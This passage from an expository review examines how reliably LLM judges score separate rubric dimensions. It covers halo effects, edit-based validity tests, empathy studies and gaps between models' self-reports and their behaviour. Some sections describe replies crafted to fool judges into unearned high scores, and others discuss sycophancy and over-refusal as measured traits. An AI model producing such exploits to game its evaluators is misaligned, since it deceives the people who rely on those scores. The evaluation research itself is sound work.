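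The variety of the replies matters as well as their number. Suppose each of two scores is the sum of a shared quality and an independent part specific to that score, which has a variance of 1. If the shared quality has a variance of 4, because the sample includes both very weak and very strong chatbots, the scores correlate at 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. If the chatbots are all similar and the shared quality has a variance of only 0.25, the scores correlate at 0.20, even with the same rater and rubric. Evaluators can therefore make dimensions look redundant by adding an incoherent chatbot to the sample, or make them look separate by testing only the best chatbots.

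Measured reliability also depends on how much the answers being judged differ in quality. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge 210 short answers to science questions on a ten-item checklist. Zhu constructed the answers so that the correct verdict on each item was already known. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong, and its verdicts had an internal consistency of 0.522 on KR-20, a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-no scores. The correct verdicts had a consistency of 0.523, so a perfect judge would have seemed no more reliable. In a simulation, Zhu kept the error rate the same and varied how much the answers differed in quality, and the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

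This can distort a correction for unreliability. Evaluators often measure reliability on a pilot with a wide range of replies, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* did when it compared human and LLM ratings on 300 selected responses. In an invented example, two scores each have a reliability of 0.90 in such a pilot but 0.60 on ordinary replies, where they correlate at 0.54. Correcting with the pilot's reliability gives a correlation of 0.60, which suggests two distinct dimensions. Correcting with the reliability on ordinary replies gives 0.90, which suggests that the dimensions largely overlap. Taking the correlation and the reliabilities from the same replies avoids this error.

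Low correlations therefore need as much scrutiny as high ones. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), five LLM judges scored outputs on six dimensions, with a separate prompt for each. Across 86 outputs, the judges' average scores correlated at only 0.07 to 0.21 among the three clear-writing dimensions, and at −0.11 to 0.09 among the three usefulness dimensions. So LLM judges don't always give every dimension the same score. The paper concludes that its dimensions measure distinct things. That may well be true, but noisy scores or very similar outputs would also produce correlations near zero. Reliability figures for each dimension would help rule out noise.

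### Five criteria and four judges

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most detailed tests of whether LLM judges separate the parts of a rubric. The test used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had asked chatbots. A judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each criterion, it rates one answer as better or much better, or calls a tie. It then considers how much each criterion should count for that question and gives an overall verdict, all in one response.

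The four judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. In the standard setting, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues call this "factor collapse" and attribute it to judges that can't meaningfully distinguish the criteria. All four judges are far weaker than the models available in late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to current judges.

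The high correlations may also come from the wide range of models compared, from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model that can barely write a coherent answer should do worse than GPT-4 on correctness, completeness and style. If the correlations are between rankings of models, with each score averaged over hundreds of questions, they could be close to 1 even if the judge separated the criteria perfectly within each model's answers. The raw correlations in Sunkavalli's essay study had the same problem.

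The rubric also links the criteria, because it defines correctness to include avoiding typos and following the user's instructions on style and formatting. An answer that ignored a request for a friendly tone should lose marks for both correctness and style.

There is some evidence that judges confuse the criteria. Feuer and colleagues found that correctness, completeness and style had excellent internal consistency but only moderate separation on HTMT and in their factor analysis. High consistency was easy to reach because they treated the benchmark's questions as the items, and with 500 items an average correlation of 0.018 is enough for an alpha of 0.90. Zhu adds that a judge with a higher alpha isn't necessarily more accurate, because it may be making the same mistakes repeatedly. But conciseness separated well from the other criteria, which would be surprising if the judges scored everything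 from one overall impression. The criteria probably correlate partly because better models do well on several of them and partly because judges confuse them. To estimate how much each contributes, the researchers would need correlations within each model's answers, and ideally experts' scores for the same answers.

Their other main test was whether the five scores could account for a judge's overall verdict. They fitted a formula that predicted the verdict from the scores, first with a fixed weight for each criterion and then with squares and products of the scores added. This is how much of the variation in verdicts remained unexplained after the better of the two fits:

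| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges departed from the rubric, but the prompt told judges to adjust the weights to each question, which a formula with the same weights for every question can't capture. Suppose a judge follows correctness alone on half the questions and style alone on the other half, and the two scores are unrelated and equally variable. The best fixed weights leave 50% of the variation unexplained, even though the judge did what the prompt allowed.

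This defence works only if the criteria differ. If correctness and style correlated at 0.93 across individual judgements, switching between them would leave only 3.5% unexplained. So either the criteria were much less alike in individual judgements than the headline correlations suggest, or the verdicts depended on something besides the five scores. Technical failures probably also contributed. When a judge's score was missing, the researchers recorded a tie, and DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores were missing between 8% and 40% of the time, depending on the setting. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave no usable safety score in 33% of comparisons.

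The share of variation explained by the five criteria rose to 99.8% when the researchers converted the judgements into Elo-style ratings, which rank models by their wins and losses as chess ratings do. Feuer and colleagues argue that this stability is an illusion, because the ratings hide inconsistent judgements. That is a fair criticism of using the ratings to show that a judge follows its rubric. But one would also expect this rise when comparing models instead of single judgements, because combining many judgements removes much of the variation between questions.

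Finally, they had judges score correctness, conciseness and style separately, to test whether asking for all the scores at once had caused the problem. The scores changed dramatically, but the order of the models stayed largely the same, and the researchers concluded that joint scoring had not caused it. The result doesn't establish this, because models as different as OPT-125M and GPT-4 will stay in the same order even when a judge's scoring changes a lot. A stable order also doesn't show that the criteria were as entangled within each model's answers when scored separately as when scored together. Sunkavalli found less halo at that level with separate calls. The test did not cover completeness or safety.

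### Whether the parts make up the whole

A judge's overall score may not be based on its sub-scores, even if those sub-scores are separate. Bhat and Varma tested this in *What makes the whole?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), using four LLMs, three prompts and four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. The sub-scores accounted for 75.5% to 93.4% of the variation in the overall scores, far more than for most of the judges in Feuer and colleagues' study. The two studies used different judges and tasks, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

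Even if the sub-scores predict the judge's overall score well, the judge may not have weighed them to reach it. When sub-scores are highly correlated, almost any weights produce nearly the same total. Suppose two sub-scores have equal spread and correlate at 0.95. A total that weights them 80% and 20% correlates at 0.98 with a total that reverses the weights. If the sub-scores were uncorrelated, the two totals would correlate at only 0.47. A judge could therefore form an overall impression first and fill in sub-scores to match, and its overall score would still look like a weighted sum of them.

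Bhat and Varma also compared how LLM judges and people seemed to rank the traits by importance. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau ranged from −0.07 to 0.20. Some of this disagreement could be noise, since estimates of importance are unstable when the traits overlap. But the results give no reason to think that an LLM judge's total uses the weights a person would choose. The rubric's structure explained 17 times as much of the variation in how judges combined the traits as the choice of model did.

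*JudgeProfile* (2026), which examined 87 attributes of responses, found that LLM judges could agree about the attributes and still choose different winners. For example, two judges might both rate Reply A as more affectionate and Reply B as more specific, but disagree about which is more empathic. An evaluator who sees only their overall verdicts can't distinguish this from a disagreement about what the replies contain.

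A more direct test is to make one part of a response worse and see which scores fall. Bhat and Varma did this and found that a judge's overall score could be easy to reconstruct from its sub-scores yet insensitive to the trait they had made worse.

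## Testing what each dimension responds to

Suppose a judge scores "acknowledges feelings" by counting endearments and "understands the specifics" by the length of the reply. If long replies contain no more endearments than short ones, the two scores will be uncorrelated. Both will also be reliable. They would pass a statistical test of whether two scores are distinct, and would still pass if the labels were swapped, but neither measures what its label describes.

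Agreement with experts is better evidence, but experts may rely on the same cues, especially if longer replies usually show more understanding. To separate a cue from the quality it accompanies, an evaluator has to vary one of them, keep everything else the same and see which scores change.

### Changing the user's message

A score for understanding should depend on what the user wrote. Psychotherapy researchers tested this by deleting clients' words from recordings, and raters still ranked the therapists in almost the same order. An evaluator of chatbots can also rewrite the user's message and leave the reply unchanged, which solves two problems with deletion. A judge could guess a deleted message from a reply that restates much of it, as Reply B does in the exam example. And if few replies misread their users, even an attentive judge will give similar scores with and without the messages.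 Rewriting the message can create a misreading in every exchange.

Reply B says that the user has failed again and is afraid of telling their spouse. An evaluator could pair it with four versions of the message:

- **Original.** The user has failed a licensing exam again and has not told their spouse.
- **Harmless change.** The same, except that the user mentions that the exam is for electricians.
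- **Contradicting change.** The user has not told their spouse because the spouse is in surgery, and can't wait to talk it over with them.
- **Deleted.** The judge sees only the reply.

Under Draft 3 of "understands the specifics", the harmless change should leave the score at 2 and the contradicting change should lower it to 0. With no message, the judge can't quote the user's words as the draft requires, so it should decline to give a score. These are invented average scores for two judges on 50 such exchanges:

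| User's message | Judge 1, specifics | Judge 1, feelings | Judge 2, specifics | Judge 2, feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Harmless change | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Contradicting change | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Deleted | No score | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The judges look equally good on the original messages, but only Judge 1 compares the reply with the message, while Judge 2 rewards replies that sound specific. The scores for feelings hardly change for either judge. This is correct under the exam rubric, which gives credit for naming a feeling whether or not the user has it. An evaluator who dislikes that result should change the rubric rather than the judge.

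Pairing the reply with a random message from another user is less work, but it makes the test too easy. A judge can tell from the topics alone that a reply about an exam doesn't fit a message about a bereavement.

Misreadings are worth testing for because a reply can sound caring and still be wrong for the user. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *EMPA* that such replies may increase a user's resistance over time. They also warn that an LLM judge asked only for a verdict can give too much credit for fluent writing. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a judge is checking whether a reply suits the user.

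### A pass rule

A judge that reacts to every edit is as useless as one that reacts to none. Chen and colleagues, who tested judges of scientific claims, therefore refuse to report a judge's sensitivity to meaningful edits without its steadiness under harmless ones. A reasonable rule for a dimension would be:

> The score moves at least one level in the expected direction after at least 80% of the edits that should change it. For each kind of edit that should not change it, the score stays the same at least 90% of the time.

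The judges in that study would fail, because they missed about two thirds of the meaningful edits. The two percentages in the rule are a matter of judgement, and the evaluator should choose them before seeing the results. Rerunning the judge on unedited exchanges also helps. If 8% of its scores change anyway, it is not a concern that 9% change after harmless edits.

Fifty edits give only a rough estimate. If 40 of them change the score as expected, the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. If 160 of 200 do, the range is 74% to 85%.

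### Editing one part of the reply

Swapping messages mainly tests understanding. To test every dimension, the evaluator can start with a reply that deserves full marks on all of them, then worsen one part at a time. In the exam example, the starting reply could be: "I'm so sorry, that must hurt. You've failed again, and keeping it secret means planning the retake without help. What do you think your spouse would say?"

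| Dimension to lower | Original words | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges feelings | "I'm so sorry, that must hurt." | "Thank you for sending this message." |
| Understands the specifics | "You've failed again, and keeping it secret means planning the retake without help." | "Setbacks happen to many people, and it can take time to recover from them." |
| Invites more | "What do you think your spouse would say?" | "Your spouse may have some thoughts about it." |

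Each replacement is about as long as the original, so a judge that relies on length won't appear to pass. Writing the edits can also expose overlap between dimensions. After the second edit, the question still mentions the spouse, which would earn a 1 for specifics under the original exam rubric. Draft 3 gives no credit for questions, so the score should fall to 0. If it falls only to 1, the judge is probably not applying that instruction.

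The evaluator then tabulates the changes in every score, not just the one that should fall. In this invented example, a judge scores 50 replies before and after each edit. The table shows how often each score fell by at least one level:

| Edit | Feelings fell | Specifics fell | Invites more fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the acknowledgement of feelings | 92% | 36% | 4% |
| Remove the understanding of specifics | 22% | 58% | 6% |
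| Remove the invitation | 4% | 8% | 96% |

"Invites more" passes if no scores rose, because it nearly always falls when an edit removes the question and rarely falls otherwise. "Understands the specifics" fails both halves of the rule. It doesn't fall after 42% of the edits that should lower it, and it does fall after 36% of those that remove only sympathy, so this judge's score for understanding evidently also measures sympathy. "Acknowledges feelings" responds to the right edit but also falls too often when the reply loses its specifics. Before blaming the judge, the evaluator should check whether some of the deleted specifics expressed a feeling.

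*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) used this kind of table to test GPT-3.5 and other models as judges of generated text. People first confirmed which criteria each edit should affect. The researchers then checked whether the models' ratings changed on those criteria and stayed steady on the others.

Human checks of the edits matter because an LLM asked to remove sympathy may also make the reply vaguer. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) used a model to lower the quality of 26 strong exam answers on one dimension at a time, keeping their meaning the same and their length within 10% of the original. Two trained raters then checked each edit. Chen and colleagues also relied on human checks, and used models from three families to write the edits, check them and judge the results.

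A judge may also detect one kind of failure on a dimension and miss another. Chen and colleagues found that all seven judges were better at detecting that a claim had been broadened than that it had been made more certain, with an average difference in sensitivity of 12 percentage points. For "understands the specifics", an evaluator could similarly separate replies that get a fact wrong from replies that turn "you may be worried" into "you're terrified".

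The edits should also cover more than one kind of conversation. *Inside the Scorer* examined the internal activity of language models that scored the essays. The activity patterns for different dimensions in the same part of the exam were more alike than those for the same dimension in different parts. A dimension that passes the test in conversations about failing an exam might therefore not pass in conversations about bereavement.

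### Changing only the surface

Some edits should not change any score. An evaluator can test this with three separate versions of Reply B, one with an extra sentence that adds nothing, one in bullet points, and one with "my dear" added. If a single version combined all three edits, a changed score would show that the judge responds to presentation, but not which edit it responded to. Reliance on length is a common problem in LLM judges.

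Whether an edit is irrelevant depends on the dimension. A change in formality shouldn't affect a score for scientific overclaiming, as Chen and colleagues point out, but it should affect a score for tone. Adding "my dear" shouldn't change a score for "understands the specifics", though it might reasonably raise one for affection. Whether it should change a score for "acknowledges feelings" depends on whether the evaluator counts an endearment as concern. Edits that lengthen a reply need similar care, since an added sentence that repeats the user's situation could deserve a higher score for specifics.

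Matching the length of replies in a dataset is a weaker safeguard against length bias than editing the replies to vary their length. In one well-known test set for AI judges, the preferred answer is never longer than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues found that, as a result, choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time, so shortness had replaced length as a cue to the preferred answer. An evaluator who makes a longer and a shorter version of the same reply avoids this problem, because neither length goes with better content.

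### Replies that earn scores they don't deserve

The evaluator can also test a dimension by writing a reply meant to earn a high rating it doesn't deserve. For "understands the specifics", that reply might be, "You failed your exam again and haven't told your spouse, so you may be feeling some difficult emotions." It connects details to a feeling, as the top level of Draft 3 requires, but that feeling would fit almost any bad news. The evaluator could revise the draft to give no credit for a feeling or consequence that general.

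Roy and colleagues automated such attacks in *PReMISE*. One LLM made 500 attempts per criterion, and a second scored the responses from 0 to 10. A third, without access to those scores, classified each response scoring 7 or more as genuine or an exploit. The *verified fool rate* is the share of all attempts that scored 7 or more and were classified as exploits.

When the third model labeled an attempt an exploit, the majority of three human annotators agreed only 72.7% of the time. If that rate applies throughout, people would confirm exploits in about 34% of attempts on the original criteria and 26% on the revised ones, rather than the reported 46.4% and 36.0%. The true rates could be higher, because the third model may have missed some exploits and a better attacker might find more. The reduction is useful, but on this estimate roughly a quarter of attempts still succeeded.

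Agreement between judges was a poor guide to this weakness. Two of the rubrics Roy and colleagues tested had nearly the same agreement (alphas of 0.58 and 0.56) but fool rates of 33% and 52%. The rubric with the lowest agreement, 0.32, had the lowest fool rate, 30%. Detailed criteria can even make cheating easier by showing the attacker exactly what to imitate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) likewise found that clarifying a rubric made LLM judges agree more with each other but not with people. An evaluator who revises a dimension should therefore repeat the edits and the attacks rather than treat better agreement as evidence of improvement.

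### Cues in the rubric itself

A judge's scores can also depend on the wording of the rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether an LLM judge would pass or fail a response. The classifiers saw only the criterion but did better than chance. The study used two benchmarks, one on health and one on research, with different criteria for each question.

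This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the responses, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A response is more likely to fail if it has to give the exact dose of a drug than if it only has to be polite, and a classifier could learn this even if every verdict were correct.

To rule out that explanation, Bagaria and colleagues had another model write one response that met each criterion and one that violated it. The judge reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they then kept the responses and reversed the meaning of the criteria, the verdict changed for 16.8% of responses from one model and 32.2% from another.

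These rates probably overstate the problem for current judges. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model now far behind the best, and another small model wrote the test responses and the reversed criteria, though the researchers checked these. Some responses should also fail both versions of a criterion. For example, a response that recommends neither rest nor exercise should fail both "recommends rest" and its reversal, "recommends exercise". Still, a judge is not usable if it reverses fewer than two in five verdicts when the response goes from meeting a criterion to violating it.

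The exam rubric uses the same wording for every reply, so the wording alone can't explain why Reply B scores higher than Reply A on a given dimension. But it could distort each reply's profile across dimensions. If the phrase "invites more" tends to produce high scores, every chatbot will appear better at inviting than at understanding. The evaluator can check this by scoring some replies on the opposite question, such as whether they discourage the user from saying more, and by including replies that clearly deserve a 0.

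### A nine-dimension rubric for emotional support

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 49 models from 1 to 10 on each of nine dimensions of emotional support. These include accurate reflection of feelings, specific validation, recall of what the user said earlier, safety in a crisis, and *advice restraint*, which means not rushing to give advice when the user wants to be heard.

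As a check on the rubric, four LLMs that had not seen it rated the overall empathy of 50 conversations. The average of their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.748 with the average of the nine scores. Individually, the models had lower correlations, between 0.47 and 0.73, and one gave usable ratings for only 27 conversations.

This is decent evidence that the total measures something other LLMs also recognise as empathy, but it is almost no evidence about the nine parts. If someone shuffled the nine labels, the average and the correlation would stay the same. The correlation could also be 0.748 if all nine scores were copies of one overall impression. *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025) suggests that LLMs' own idea of empathy is a general average of its dimensions rather than a detailed grasp of each. A rating without a rubric is therefore better suited to checking the total than the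 individual dimensions.

Huang and colleagues have better evidence for advice restraint. Between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the restraint score fell by 2.44 points while the nine-dimension average fell by only 0.32. The restraint score alone accounts for 0.27 of that 0.32, because it is one of nine scores in the average. GPT-5 also offered unsolicited advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1, which supports the score's label. When the researchers told GPT-5 to reflect and validate instead of advising, its restraint score rose by 3.46. Judges from two other companies found smaller but clear increases of 1.67 and 1.50. An evaluator who looked only at the average could have missed the problem, so this is one of the clearest cases of a useful sub-score.

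The researchers also tested the dimensions with five scripted responders, all the same model given different instructions. One tried to do everything well. Of the others, one refused and referred the user elsewhere, one agreed gushingly, one gave information without emotion, and one pushed lists of advice. The researchers made 16 predictions about how particular responders' scores would compare, and 13 held. The emotionless responder, for example, scored 8.5 for safety but only 2.4 for reflecting feelings, so the judge was not giving every dimension the same score.

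All three failed predictions involved the responder that refused. It offered no advice of its own but scored 2.0 for advice restraint, and it named crisis services on every turn but scored 2.1 for safety. Huang and colleagues count this in the rubric's favour, because the judge distinguished warm restraint from brushing someone off. That explanation is convincing for safety, since the rubric explicitly gives the lowest score to referrals that come across as deflection. It is less convincing for advice restraint, because the same responder scored between 1.1 and 1.2 for reflecting feelings, recall and following the user's emotions, and a judge with a general bias against that responder would have given the same low scores.

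The gushing responder was told to give advice on every turn, but it scored 7.0 for advice restraint, far above the advice-pusher's 2.4. It may not have followed its instructions, or its warmth may have raised the score. A sixth responder that listened briefly and coldly but never gave advice would help settle this. It should score high for restraint and low for reflecting feelings.

### What recipients feel

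Edits can show what a score responds to, but an evaluator needs evidence from outside the rubric to show whether that matters to anyone. Huang and colleagues applied their rubric to 65 real support conversations in which the people seeking help had rated their supporters. The average rubric score correlated at only 0.17 to 0.19 with the seekers' ratings of empathy, and at about 0.05 with how much their distress fell.

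These figures are low partly because most ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, which left little variation to predict. The sample is also small, so the true correlation with the seekers' ratings of empathy could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.4. Still, while LLMs agreed fairly well with the rubric about which conversations were empathic (0.748), these lower figures leave it unclear whether the people in such conversations would agree.

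Observers can't fill this gap, because they are reading about someone else's experience. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared AI replies with human ones, including some from trained crisis responders, and rated the AI replies as more compassionate even when they knew who had written them. The 431 participants in *Empathy on Demand* (2026) were closer to the recipient's position, though being placed in a scenario is still different from having been harassed. Each received a scenario of verbal harassment and rated three responses to it, from an AI, a mental health professional and someone without training. They gave the AI responses an average of 4.95 for perspective-taking, compared with 4.23 for the professionals and 4.11 for the untrained people.

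### What recipients choose

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people decide who would respond to them. In three studies, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died. Each time they chose a deck labelled "human" or "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it. In the fourth study, they described situations from their own lives and received replies written for them. The last two columns show how much higher the AI replies scored on a 7-point scale:

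| Study | Chose a human | AI's lead in empathy | AI's lead in feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, imagined situations | 57.1% | 0.89 (one combined score) | – |
| 2, imagined situations | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 3, human replies selected for quality | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 4, participants' own situations | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

People chose humans somewhat more often but gave the AI replies higher ratings. These results are compatible because participants chose before seeing the reply, so their choices reflect what they thought of the source, while their ratings also reflect what they read. Daryl Cameron, one of the researchers, suggests in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that people may accept somewhat less empathy if it comes from someone they know well. The experiments didn't test this, since the human replies came from strangers.

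The ratings also have a weakness, because people rated only replies from the source they had chosen for that situation. Those who rated AI replies may have been in a different mood or facing a different problem from those who rated human ones. Randomly assigning people AI or human replies would allow a fairer comparison of the replies themselves.

Wenger and colleagues scored "empathy", a judgement of the reply, separately from "feeling heard", the reader's own reaction. AI's lead was almost the same on both scores in all three studies that used them, so either score alone would have led to the same conclusion about how AI compares with humans. Participants also rated AI replies as taking more effort than human ones, although the AI made no emotional effort in writing them. Either people answered as if the AI were human or they rated something else about the text, such as its polish, so an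 evaluator would be wrong to read the score as a measure of the AI's effort.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Recipients can say whether they felt understood, but they may like a reply that harms them. *What Users Cannot See* includes three dimensions for endorsing a user's view of events. LLM judges found each of these behaviours in 19% to 40% of 8,930 AI replies. A user who is wrong about a friend's motives may feel very well supported by a reply that agrees. Each kind of claim therefore needs its own evidence:

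| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| The score measures understanding of the user's situation | Message swaps and single-dimension edits, with people checking the right answers |
| The reply makes people feel understood | Ratings by the people who wrote the messages |
| People prefer one style of reply | Choices between unlabelled replies to their own messages |
| People want this kind of support from an AI | Choices between sources, with honest labels |
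| The support helps people | Later distress, decisions or relationships, after random assignment |

Neither study can support the last claim in the table. Huang and colleagues say they did not measure users' well-being, and raters in the study by Wenger and colleagues gave their ratings right after reading.

Outside evidence for scoring a dimension separately should be about that dimension. For example, an evaluator could take users who are unsure what to tell their spouse, randomly assign them replies that differ only in whether they connect the details of the situation, and ask the next day whether the users had decided. If connecting the details helped users decide and adding sympathy did not, that would be a good reason to report "understands the specifics" separately. A correlation between the total score and the outcome wouldn't show which dimension was responsible.

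## Which character traits vary together across AI models

Someone choosing between chatbots needs to know how traits vary across models. If the warmest models were always the most honest, one score would rank them correctly on both traits. Some researchers compare finished models, while others change one trait in a model and measure how the others change. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of traits, because models that differ in warmth usually differ in many other ways.

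### Why human traits may be a poor guide

Psychologists often describe human personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers found these factors by analysing how people differ, and language models may differ in other ways. Talkative people tend to be cheerful, for example, perhaps because of temperament. A language model's manner depends on the text it learned from and on *post-training*, the later stage in which a developer shapes how it behaves as an assistant. If one company trains its models to be cheerful and brief, and another to be solemn and wordy, the cheerful models will be less talkative.

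Models from the same developer are also likely to resemble each other. If one company released six friendly, cautious models and a rival released six blunt, bold ones, friendliness and caution would correlate almost perfectly across the 12 models. That correlation would reflect the choices of only two companies, and a third could weaken it by releasing a friendly, bold model.

Post-training can also remove the differences between models that a correlation between traits depends on. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) scored leading models on 144 traits using Elo-style ratings. All the models converged on a systematic, methodical and analytical manner and suppressed traits such as remorse and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

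Personality questionnaires written for people have not worked well on language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes a 2023 study in which Dorner and colleagues gave a Big Five questionnaire to three models. The models' answers did not fall into the five groups found in people's answers, and the models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite. Either the models' self-descriptions are uninformative, or the Big Five is the wrong list of traits for them.

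### A questionnaire written for language models

Contreras tried to distinguish these explanations by writing a questionnaire about behaviour that varies among language models. It covers 12 topics, including agreeing with users too readily, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested detail. Each topic has 20 statements for the model to rate from 1 to 5 and five multiple-choice scenarios, making 300 items in all. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

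A factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each. Contreras then tested whether the factors would reappear in a second analysis, using *Tucker's congruence coefficient*:

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are statement i's loadings on the factor in the two analyses. A value of 1 means that one set of loadings is a multiple of the other, and researchers usually treat 0.95 or more as equivalence. The lowest value was 0.957.

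The two analyses used the first 15 and last 15 runs of the same 25 models, so the result shows that the models answer consistently, but another 25 models could still produce different factors. Contreras ran a harder test by leaving out one developer's models at a time. At least 90% of the statements stayed with their original factor each time, but without OpenAI's four models the coefficient for verbosity fell to 0.611.

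Choosing five factors also took some judgement. One standard procedure suggested keeping many small factors, so Contreras compared solutions with five to nine. The five-factor solution reproduced the correlations between statements poorly, scoring 0.646 on a fit index where researchers usually look for at least 0.90. Responsiveness draws on 11 of the 12 topics, so it may be a model's general description of itself as a good assistant. Guardedness is the most clearly separate factor, and its correlations with the other four all fall between -0.09 and 0.09.

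The new factors may overlap with the Big Five more than they seem to. None of the 25 correlations between the two sets was statistically significant after Contreras corrected for the number of comparisons, but with only 25 models, a real overlap can easily fail to reach significance. The largest correlation was 0.53, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.76.

A more serious doubt is that the scenarios and statements ranked the models in unrelated ways, with an average correlation of −0.07, even though they covered the same topics. A model that rated itself as cautious was no more likely than others to choose the cautious option in a scenario. So the questionnaire lacks convergent validity, even without comparing its results to the models' actual behavior.

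### Self-descriptions and behaviour

To test how the models behave, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary requests, four for each factor, and collected five replies to each from every model. Three LLM judges rated the 2,500 replies on the five traits, but no judge rated replies from its own company's models. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies. The table shows how average scores from each source correlated across the 25 models.

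| Trait | What a high score means | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, structures answers, engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Keeps to the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests, is cautious | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
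| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The models' descriptions of themselves barely correlated with how people rated them (average correlation 0.09, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Guardedness is the clearest example, because people and judges agreed fairly well about which models were guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

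Random error in the human ratings doesn't explain the gap. Their reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, which would still allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 with a perfect questionnaire. Correcting for error raises the correlation for verbosity to 0.71 but leaves the other four between −0.18 and 0.26. The verbosity result is uncertain because the interval around the uncorrected correlation of 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70.

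Random error does affect the study's comparison of how judges and people rated verbosity. The judges' ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a model's replies, and people's ratings at only 0.44. Much of this gap may come from noise in people's ratings rather than a bias in the judges. The reliability of people's ratings was just 0.31, so their correlation with word count could hardly exceed √0.31 = 0.56. Dividing 0.44 by 0.56 gives 0.79, which is close to the judges' figure. People may have relied on length almost as much as the judges did, with more noise because each model's human score came from a median of only 37 ratings. Length is also a reasonable cue to verbosity, although a long reply need not contain any disclaimers or unrequested offers.

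The responsiveness ratings raise a different concern about LLM judges. The models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's. If a single quality were behind all three sets of scores, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be just over 0.3, roughly the self-report–judge correlation multiplied by the judge–people correlation. The shortfall could be chance, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. If it is real, LLMs share an idea of a good assistant that people don't fully share. An evaluator who checked a model's questionnaire answers against an LLM judge would then find good agreement and wrongly take it as evidence about the model's behaviour.

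Questions about specific actions may predict a model's behaviour better than questions about broad traits. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on four tasks and compared the Big Five with questions about a model's intentions towards one particular action, based on the Theory of Planned Behavior from psychology. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, while Big Five scores did not. In separate conversations, self-reports predicted only behaviour that depended little on the immediate prompt. Giving a model a persona made its self-reports more stable but did not make its behaviour match them. Contreras asked about broad tendencies in separate conversations, a combination that would be expected to give the weakest results.

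Each correlation in the table compares two measures of the same trait, so none of them shows whether the five traits are separate in behaviour. To test that, an evaluator would correlate people's ratings of different traits, such as boldness and deference, across the models, though 25 models would give only a rough answer.

### Changing one trait and measuring the others

Researchers can get around the shortage of models by making their own. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, took three open-weight models and pushed each of them towards one trait at a time. They used a battery of 24 traits, including agreeableness, caring about the user, sycophancy, spitefulness, honesty-humility and power-seeking. They raised each trait in up to four ways:

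- an instruction in the system prompt
- eight examples in the conversation
- *fine-tuning*, or further training, on 50 examples
- reinforcement learning that rewarded replies for showing the trait

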